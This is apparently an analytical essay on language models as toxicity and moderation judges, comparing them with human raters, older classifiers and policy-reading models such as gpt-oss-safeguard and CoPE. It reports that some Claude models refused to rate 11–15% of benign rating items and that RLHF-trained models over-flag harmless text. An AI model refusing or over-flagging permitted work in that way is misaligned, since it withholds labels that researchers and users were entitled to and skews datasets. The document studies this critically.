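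Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had 15 people rate each of 521 sentences for toxicity on a scale from 1 to 7. They also tested ten recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. Agreement among the raters was 0.68 by Krippendorff's alpha. The models' agreement with the panel's average was 0.91 with a minimal prompt and 0.94 with a long prompt that included rated examples.

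By the reasoning used for DICES, a typical rater would score about 0.80 against this panel's average, and a perfect predictor of the shared view would score about 0.98. The models score 0.91 to 0.94, which is equivalent to the average of three to five raters. If this carries over to real comments, a single query to a current model predicts what people think at least as well as the three votes that many datasets rely on.

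This result may not carry over to real comments. Another language model, Grok 4.1, wrote the sentences at requested levels of toxicity, and they probably have much less of the slang, dialect and missing context that make real comments hard to judge. The researchers also left out the most toxic sentences to protect the raters.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that the language models' ratings were much closer to the panel's than the older classifiers' were. After conversion to the seven-point scale, Perspective's scores were on average 0.82 points too low and Detoxify's 1.03, compared with an average error of 0.16 in either direction for the language models. The comparison puts Perspective at a disadvantage because its scores don't measure severity. If half of all readers find a sentence slightly rude, Perspective could correctly score it 0.5, which converts to 4 out of 7, while the raters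 could correctly give it a 2.

The models' toxicity ratings depended more on the details of the prompt than their sentiment ratings did. Changing only the rating scale could move a model's average toxicity score by up to 0.93 points. Most of this effect came from a scale of −3 to 3, on which the models rated sentences too high, probably because zero looks like "neutral" rather than "moderately toxic". No model was best under every combination of prompt and scale. GLM-5.3 came first in four of the twelve combinations and ninth in two others, so a ranking of models based on one prompt is unreliable.

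Tests on chatbot replies give less consistent results. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with six annotators at a kappa of 0.71 on 90 replies, about as well as the annotators agreed with one another. In *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), model judges matched human raters 62% to 71% of the time, with every judge below 60% on self-harm. Newer models are not always better. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, matched human labels on 93% of 200 replies, while Claude Sonnet 5 matched them on 82%.

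### Predicting one person instead of the average

A current model loses its advantage when the aim is to predict what a particular person will think. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 Americans each rated the same 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). The researchers deliberately chose many borderline requests, such as a question about which objects the academic literature mentions most often in cases of self-harm.

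On a scale from 0 to 1, random guesses had an average error of 0.386, and GPT-4.1 without examples had 0.263. Showing GPT-4.1 the panel's average ratings of 100 other requests lowered its error only to 0.254. When it instead saw one person's ratings of those requests and predicted that person's other ratings, the error fell to 0.196. GPT-5 did no better, with 0.256 and 0.195. A more capable model cannot tell from the text alone which readers will mind a request.

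Here too, demographic details would be a poor substitute for a person's own ratings. The raters' backgrounds and psychological traits explained about 2% of the variation in their ratings, or 7% when the researchers included combinations of traits. Features of the request explained 27%. People who had experienced more toxicity online gave higher ratings, and more educated people gave lower ones.

Some models also refused to rate some of the texts. In PluriHarms, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 11% of the items and Claude Opus 4 refused 15%, although they only had to rate the requests. If models refuse the most harmful texts more often, a model-labelled dataset will be missing more of the labels that matter most.

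### Models that agree with one another

Researchers often support a model's judgments by showing that other models agree. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) used GPT-5 to judge the safety of replies. GPT-5's agreement with people had a kappa of 0.68, compared with 0.82 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.83 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The paper takes the higher figures as further evidence that GPT-5 is reliable and unbiased. But the three models could equally agree more because they share tendencies that people don't have.

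Vaugrante and Hagendorff found the same pattern, and their panel was large enough to check whether the models departed from it independently. If they had, models that agreed with the panel at 0.91 to 0.94 should have agreed with one another at roughly 0.85 to 0.91, but they agreed at 0.96. So the models largely departed from the raters on the same sentences and in the same direction. Their agreement doesn't show whether they shared a mistake or read the sentences better than the panel did.

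Using several models still helps with errors they don't share. Each model had its own tendency to rate too high or too low, and averaging three judges built on different models reduced the average size of this error by 35% for toxicity. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026), three judges scored the same replies from one model, and the share counted as successful attacks was 22% with GPT-4o as the judge, 20% with GLM-5.2 and 17% with GPT-5.5. The three were unanimous on 87% of the replies that all of them had judged, but the paper warns that automated judges can share systematic errors.

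### Over-flagging, politics and hidden abuse

*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, a survey by five Google researchers (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), reviews how platforms and researchers use language models against abuse. It includes no new experiments, so it is only as strong as the work it cites. It reports that GPT-4 reached F1 scores above 0.75 on standard benchmarks, "rivaling the inter-annotator agreement of non-expert humans". Help Net Security's press report, *Google study finds LLMs are embedded at every stage of abuse detection*, said that GPT-4 matches or exceeds such annotators. The survey is more careful, adding that large models often beat crowdworkers in consistency "if not always in accuracy". Comparing GPT-4's F1 scores with inter-annotator agreement is also imprecise, because F1 measures how well a model matches a set of labels, not how often people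 agree with each other.

The survey found that the direction of a model's errors depends on its training. Flan-T5 and OPT-IML, which had learned to follow instructions from ordinary examples, labelled too few texts as abusive. Work cited in the survey links this to training data in which most examples were negative. Llama-2-Chat and GPT-3.5, which had also been trained on human feedback to avoid harm, labelled too many texts as abusive. These tendencies held across several datasets and prompts, so repeating the question would not remove them.

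All four models are old, and newer ones don't all differ from people in the same direction. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged far more of Civil Comments than the crowd did, and when only one of three Arabic annotators saw sexism, GPT-5.6 Terra often agreed with that annotator. GPT-4o-mini erred the other way in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, where it passed an unsafe reply as safe in 13 of its 14 disagreements with people. A developer has to measure whether each model flags more or less than people do, preferably on texts like the ones it will label.

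Models can also bring a political slant. The survey cites research in which several language models showed distinct political leanings when labelling news text for media bias. Human raters have leanings too, but in a crowd these differ and partly cancel out, whereas a single model applies the same leaning to every text. The panels in this section provide little evidence about dialect. DICES records its raters' race, gender and age, but not whether they know African American English. The best reason to expect problems with dialect is still the evidence that reward models score standard English higher.

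Implicit abuse, such as a politely worded stereotype or a coded insult, is hard for both people and language models to label, although a model with broad knowledge might be expected to outdo crowdworkers. Annotators of ToxiGen, a dataset made up mostly of such statements, agreed only moderately about which ones were harmful. Kath and colleagues report that models rated the same implicitly abusive sentence harmful with one prompt and neutral with another. The models also relied on surface features, so they flagged harmless sentences that mentioned a sensitive group and missed insults that used a euphemism. Similarly, an apology in a chatbot's reply can make a model judge the reply safer than it is.

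The survey recommends asking a model for its reasons before its verdict, and says this helps the model tell a hateful slur from a reclaimed one. On DICES, asking for an analysis first raised GPT-4's correlation with the panel but lowered Llama 3.1's and GPT-3.5's, which is a reason to test the method on each model.

### Training the next classifier on a model's labels

Running a large model on every post is too slow and expensive for a big platform. Developers therefore have the large model label a sample of posts, as crowdworkers did for Civil Comments, and train a small classifier on the labels.

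The best measured example in the survey comes from media bias. Three language models labelled 48,330 texts, and each text received the majority label. Classifiers trained on these labels scored 5% to 9% higher than the language models that supplied the labels, as measured by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing. They also came close to or beat classifiers trained on expert labels.

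As in the weak-to-strong experiments, training may have averaged out scattered errors, and the vote of three models had already removed some. The comparison also favoured the classifiers, which had been trained for the task, while the language models worked from a prompt. Kath and colleagues' claim that the approach is directly transferable to abuse is a prediction, and *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (2025) gives some evidence against it. Language models labelled hate speech and abuse while playing annotators of different backgrounds, and classifiers trained on those labels did worse when tested against human labels.

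Errors that the language models share will remain after both the vote and the training, and training can make them worse. Suppose a small classifier learned from Claude Haiku 5.5's labels, and its only input was whether a post contained "you" at least four times. Haiku flagged 51% of such posts that the crowd had judged non-toxic, so with a cut-off of 0.5 the classifier would flag every post with four or more uses of "you". A real classifier would also see the other words, but training on these labels would still push it to treat "you" as a sign of toxicity.

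Kath and colleagues call this "circular bias", because the labels come to reflect a model's safety training instead of the abuse that people encounter. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* ran the same risk as developers who filtered and graded with Perspective, because the researchers used GPT-4o-mini both to clean their training data and to grade the finished models. When they checked GPT-4o-mini's judgments against human labels, they found that 13 of the 100 replies it had passed as safe were unsafe.

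Human labels can lose this value if people see a model's answer before settling on their own. For *AICompanionBench* (2026), a trained annotator sorted 2,123 conversations with AI companions into eight unsafe categories and a ninth for the rest. The annotator's labels agreed with those of six language models, taken together, at a kappa of only 0.59. The annotator then revised the labels while looking at the models' predictions, and the revised labels became the reference. Some of the changes surely corrected slips. But a language model tested on these labels will get credit for repeating any mistake the annotator adopted from the six models' predictions. Dataset builders who want to prevent this need to keep a sample of the labels from before anyone saw a prediction.

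## Classifiers that follow a written policy

GPT-4 and the human raters disagreed about whether a chatbot may give marriage advice. Adding more raters would not have settled the disagreement, but a written policy could. If a platform's policy forbids such advice, "unsafe" is the correct label for that reply, whatever an annotator thinks of the advice. This is the third meaning of "correct" described at the start, and it changes the annotator's job from judging the advice to applying the policy.

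### Asking for a view or for a rule

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways to collect labels. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own view, so the dataset works like a survey. In prescriptive annotation, they apply guidelines that express one view, whether or not they share it. A researcher who studies how opinions on hate speech differ needs descriptive labels, while a platform that trains a model to enforce its policy needs prescriptive ones. Most dataset builders have chosen neither, and Röttger and colleagues think the resulting labels neither measure opinion properly nor apply a rule consistently.

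A split vote under descriptive annotation may be a real difference of opinion that is worth keeping. Under prescriptive annotation, it is an error to fix, because either an annotator misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines don't cover the text.

Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20. Every group labelled the same 200 tweets from the Davidson dataset as hateful or not.

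| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Detailed guidelines made a very large difference, but the short definition made none. Annotators given only the definition seem to have fallen back on their own views, so telling people to apply a one-sentence rule achieves little.

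We can also use the formula for kappa to calculate how often each group used the rarer label, presumably "hateful", which gives about 21%, 17% and 20%. The guidelines therefore barely changed the share of "hateful" votes, but mainly led annotators to agree more on which tweets should get them.

Annotators can agree closely and still misread the guidelines in the same way. Röttger and colleagues also accept that no guidelines cover every case, and that annotators fill the gaps with their own judgement. *Let Guidelines Guide You*, a follow-up from 2024, adds that annotators seldom record which guideline they applied. Without that record, a dataset builder who changes one guideline can't tell which labels depended on it.

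### OpenAI's classifier of 2022

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI produced the prescriptive labels used to train its first moderation service. The labeling instructions divided each category into subcategories. A derogatory stereotype counted as hateful, for example, but quoting hate speech to comment on it did not. The team met regularly to review borderline texts and cases where outside annotators and OpenAI's own auditors disagreed, then made the instructions more specific.

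Auditors could not rely on overall accuracy because violations were rare. Only 0.04% of sampled user prompts involved self-harm, so an annotator who never used that label would have been right 99.96% of the time. Instead, auditors checked two samples per category: ten texts that annotators had labelled as violations, which revealed wrong flags, and ten that the current model scored above 50%, which revealed violations that annotators had missed. A violation that both the annotators and the model had missed would not appear in either sample.

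To find more mistakes, the team periodically split the training data in half, trained a model on each half, and had each model score the other half. They flagged every label that the model's prediction contradicted, and auditors checked a random portion of these. If more than 30% were wrong, people relabelled all the flagged texts. Reviewers rejected more than 30% of the labels that Zhu and colleagues' algorithm flagged, so this rule would have triggered relabelling there too. OpenAI's procedure is safer than theirs because people choose the new label. Like confident learning, though, it does little to catch misreadings that annotators share.

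The table compares the finished classifier with Perspective by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a classifier that ranks every violation above every harmless text.

| Test labels | Perspective | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's, hateful content | 0.691 | 0.797 |
| OpenAI's, violence | 0.520 | 0.737 |
| Jigsaw's, toxic | 0.977 | 0.930 |
| Jigsaw's, threat | 0.749 | 0.614 |
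| TweetEval, hate | 0.596 | 0.647 |
| Stormfront forum, hate | 0.875 | 0.905 |

Each classifier did best on labels that followed its own company's definitions, even though OpenAI had trained on half of Jigsaw's training data. The first four rows are therefore weak evidence of which classifier is better. The last two are fairer comparisons, and in them OpenAI's classifier has a modest lead on hate speech.

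The classifier had some familiar faults. Early versions labelled the text "black women." hateful with high confidence. Adding 69,000 artificial examples helped, but the word "gay" could still raise a text's hate score. Only about 5% of the training texts were not in English. The classifier learned the policy only through labels, so a new definition of hateful content would have required new labels. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation information for developers* describes a similar cycle of collecting and labelling data for a later model, from 2024.

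### GPT-4 and human moderators

A model that can read the policy itself needs far fewer labels. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023) describes a procedure in which policy experts write a guideline and label a small "golden set" of examples. GPT-4 then labels the same examples from the guideline alone. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 for its reasons, clarify the guideline's wording and repeat the process until they are satisfied. OpenAI claims this cuts the time needed to change a policy from months to hours.

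OpenAI also compared GPT-4 with human moderators. The Decoder's *Content moderation might undergo a rapid transformation with GPT-4* reports that experienced moderators did better than GPT-4 in every area tested, though often only slightly, and that lightly trained moderators matched it. Semafor's *Can ChatGPT become a content moderator* reports that GPT-4 beat the lightly trained group. OpenAI was testing its own product, and GPT-4 is now several generations old.

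The golden set is useful for finding unclear wording but unsuitable as a final test. If experts revise a policy until GPT-4 agrees with them on 95 of 100 examples, they have fitted the wording to those examples and need fresh ones to measure accuracy. The procedure also can't reveal an ambiguity that GPT-4 and the experts happen to resolve the same way.

Researchers outside OpenAI tested a similar idea by giving GPT-3.5 the rules of individual Reddit communities. *Watch Your Language* (2024) reports 82% accuracy and 95% precision on comments from r/movies, meaning that 95% of the comments the model flagged were violations. If half the test comments were violations, the model must have missed about a third of them.

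For large volumes of content, OpenAI suggests training a much smaller model on GPT-4's labels. But the smaller model learns only one version of the policy, so it must be retrained when the policy changes.

### gpt-oss-safeguard

In October 2025, OpenAI released two open models, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, that take a policy along with each text and reason about whether the text breaks it. Developers can change the policy without retraining the model, so they need labels only for testing. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (OpenAI, 2025) gives these results in per cent. Safety Reasoner is the model OpenAI uses internally.

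| Model | Right under every policy | F1, OpenAI's 2022 test set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2 | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5 | 80.4 | 76.7 |

The scores in the first column are lower than the models' accuracy on a single policy, because each test supplied several policies at once and a model got credit only if it was right about all of them. If there were five policies and errors were independent, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would score about 47%. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so we can't calculate the actual accuracy per policy.

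The public test sets are an imperfect measure of how well the models follow a policy. OpenAI paired the 2022 labels with its internal policies, adapting one to allow for later changes. It used a short handwritten prompt for ToxicChat, a collection of user messages to a chatbot. The people who labelled these texts may have used somewhat different rules, in which case a model that followed the new wording exactly would lose points.

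OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, especially on complex risks. The gpt-oss-safeguard models are also too slow and expensive to run on everything, so internally OpenAI uses small classifiers to choose which texts Safety Reasoner assesses. Safety Reasoner never assesses a violation that the small classifiers miss, so their labelling errors still matter.

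The models write out their reasoning, which might help a moderator check a decision. But OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain invented content, including rules that are not in the policy.

### CoPE

CoPE is a much smaller model, with nine billion parameters, from the start-up Zentropi. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained the model on the same texts under contradictory policies so that it would follow whatever policy it receives instead of a general idea of harm. For example, one hate speech policy might prohibit even subtle slights against many groups, while another prohibits only threats of violence against a few. A text containing a subtle slight violates the first policy but not the second, so a model that ignores the policy can't label the text correctly under both.

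For each subject, the team wrote a moderate policy and four stricter or looser versions. For some subjects, they then made three to five small changes to each version, such as removing one group from the list of protected groups.

The labels came mostly from GPT-4. The researchers had another language model, Claude 3 Opus, reword each policy without changing its meaning. SafetyKit, a moderation tool built on GPT-4, labelled the texts under both wordings. People reviewed only the texts whose two labels differed, then revised the policy and repeated the process until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 above 0.9. They also corrected some of the final labels by hand where different versions of a policy had produced different labels.

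This is an efficient way to find vague wording, but like any test of agreement, it misses errors that both sets of labels share. If GPT-4 misunderstands an idiom under both wordings, the labels match and nobody reviews them. The paper also describes 0.9 as the agreement that human readers of a policy should reach, but the procedure measures agreement between two sets of GPT-4's labels.

The paper reports these F1 scores, in per cent. Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma were built around fixed categories of harm.

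| Test set | CoPE | GPT-4o | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, Zentropi's | 91 | 87 | 74 | 80 |
| Hate speech, Ethos (public) | 84 | 84 | 83 | 82 |
| Toxic speech, Zentropi's | 90 | 75 | – | – |
| Sexual content, Zentropi's | 89 | 82 | 60 | 85 |
| Self-harm, Zentropi's | 88 | 88 | 73 | 78 |
| Harassment, Zentropi's | 73 | 30 | – | 52 |

CoPE led Llama Guard 3 by 17 points on Zentropi's hate speech data but by one point on Ethos, the only public test set. The fixed classifiers were at a disadvantage on Zentropi's data because its policies didn't match their categories, and a model that accepts any policy has a real advantage there. But Zentropi made its test labels in the same way as CoPE's training labels, so CoPE may also have learned SafetyKit's labeling habits. Matching GPT-4o at a small fraction of its size is still useful, if the result holds elsewhere.

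Chakrabarti and colleagues tested CoPE only in English and did not audit it for bias against particular groups. Nobody outside Zentropi, the company that developed CoPE, seems to have published a test of it. According to ROOST, which maintains a collection of open safety models, Zentropi announced a second version, CoPE-B-A4B, in May 2026. Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B* reports results on policies that the model had not seen in training, but Zentropi again supplied the test texts and labels, and used language models to help relabel the texts.

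### Outside tests of policy-reading models

The best independent evidence concerns other models. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) collected 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, many with images. Two of the researchers labelled each post under Bluesky's categories, agreeing at a kappa of 0.81, and a third resolved disagreements. The table shows results for 1,000 random posts, 27 of which the researchers considered violations. Recall is the share of violations that a system found.

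| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky's own moderation | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Gemma 4 (open model) | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

The paper's headline claim is that the best model nearly tripled the F1 score of Bluesky's system. The margin may be smaller, because the paper also reports that Bluesky had flagged 0.6% of these posts, or six posts. If all six were among the 27 violations, Bluesky's recall was 22% and its F1 score was 0.36. With so few violations, the estimated differences between models are also imprecise.

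Even Gemini 3.5, the most accurate model, was wrong about nearly half of the posts it flagged. It correctly flagged about 18 violations and wrongly flagged about 15 other posts. At that rate, it would wrongly flag 15,000 of every million posts. Bluesky's system wrongly flagged none in this sample, so a platform that removes posts automatically might reasonably prefer it despite its lower F1.

Detailed rules helped models, as they had helped Röttger and colleagues' annotators. Models given only the category names and definitions flagged far too many posts. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the share of posts flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. Bluesky doesn't publish its human moderators' rules, so the researchers used those of Hive, the company that supplies its automated labels. Llama Guard, which was trained on fixed categories, scored 0.14, compared with 0.44 for the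 general model it was built from. It still scored lower than that model when given the full policy.

Two other papers suggest that models still struggle with unfamiliar or complicated policies. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested ten leading language models and five classifiers that accept custom policies, and found them "far from reliable", especially when one rule depended on another or a policy defined a new concept. *AdaGuard* (2026) introduces a classifier for custom policies. Its four-billion-parameter version reached 89.3% accuracy on one test set. The eight-billion-parameter version did slightly better on that set and reached 76.8% on a different collection of rules.

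On the first test set, the larger AdaGuard also identified exactly which rules a text had broken in only 77.1% of examples. So in at least 12% of examples, it gave the right verdict but the wrong list of rules. A user who received that list as an explanation would be contesting the wrong set of rules.

### What a written rule can settle

A specific enough policy can settle disputes about thresholds. In the earlier example, one annotator always found "You're being ridiculous" offensive and another never did. If a policy allows criticism of behaviour and prohibits insults about character, both should label the sentence acceptable, even if the first still finds it offensive.

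A policy is also easier to correct than a set of labels. Suppose a platform bans profanity, and its classifier removes "I saw his ass yesterday", which is harmless in African American English. If the classifier was trained on labelled tweets, the platform has to find and relabel the affected tweets, then retrain it. With a classifier that is given the policy as input, the platform can edit the policy to ban only profanity aimed at somebody. This fix depends on the model interpreting the idiom correctly, which none of the tests above measures.

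Test labels still have to change with the policy. If an edit affects 5% of the golden set, people must find and relabel those examples, or the platform will count correct decisions as errors. Finding them is easier if annotators recorded the rule behind each label.

Vague terms remain a problem for models as well as people. Majumdar and colleagues asked models to cite the parts of the policy that supported their decisions. When Gemma 4 labelled a post "rude" and another open model, Qwen 3.5, labelled it safe, Gemma tended to cite the definition of "rude" and Qwen tended to cite the exceptions. Bluesky could settle this by adding a rule about which takes priority, but each addition makes the policy longer. Bluesky's policy has about 3,000 words and Meta's has about 26,000.

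A classifier can apply a bad policy accurately, and if the policy is a censor's, higher accuracy makes the censorship more effective. Chakrabarti and colleagues write that CoPE's training does not depend on whether a policy's answers are wise. They acknowledge that governments could use such a model for censorship, and cite a report that laws in at least 21 countries require or encourage platforms to use machine learning to remove disfavoured speech. CoPE's licence could forbid such use, but it would be hard to enforce against a government.

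### The case for automation and the EFF's criticism

The people who sell these models argue that human moderation works badly at this scale. OpenAI says that moderators interpret policies differently, take time to learn each change and suffer from constant exposure to abuse. In *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, Willner (2026) draws on his experience running moderation teams to argue that classifiers always lagged behind policy because each change required months of relabelling. Willner co-founded Zentropi, so he has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but Jigsaw's long-fixed definition of toxicity illustrates the problem he describes. Perspective is closing, so many forums also need a replacement they can adapt to their own rules.

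The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, accepts that automated moderation is permanent and can spare people distressing work. In its two-part article *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, York and McSherry (2026) object that companies have expanded it without enough transparency or means of appeal. According to leaked Meta documents they cite, the company's systems for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic content 77% of the time. They also point to the suppression of Palestinian content and the misclassification of LGBTQ+ content as explicit, and note that the people hired to train the models still have to read the abuse.

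Most of these examples come from older systems, so they are not direct evidence against classifiers that read a policy. But the makers of the newer models have done little to show that the problem is gone. CoPE's tests were only in English. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard in 14 languages, but on general knowledge questions rather than on applying a policy.

EFF's recommendations include telling users when automation made a decision, regularly auditing systems for bias (including those bought from vendors), and letting users appeal to a human moderator and explain the context. Appeals address an error that no policy can fix. A model given only "Keep the hell out" may correctly apply a rule against hostility to those words, and running it again will probably give the same answer, but the commenter can explain that the comment was about a film title. CoPE outputs only a yes or no, so the commenter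 has no explanation to dispute, and a published policy helps only if the platform also says which rule it applied.

Appeals would give platforms better test labels too, though only for posts they removed. Nobody appeals when the classifier misses a threat, so a platform that measured itself by successful appeals could improve its record by flagging less. It would also need to check a random sample of the posts it left up.

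The two sides differ most over who should have to use these tools. Willner describes spending about an hour building a filter for requests to undress real people in images, and concludes that platforms without one have chosen not to stop the abuse. York and McSherry ask lawmakers not to mandate automated moderation, even indirectly. Willner's argument is strong for such blatant requests but weaker for rudeness or harassment, because the definitions are disputed and CoPE scored lowest on harassment. He also tested his filter only on the examples he used to build it, and expected it to be less accurate on others.
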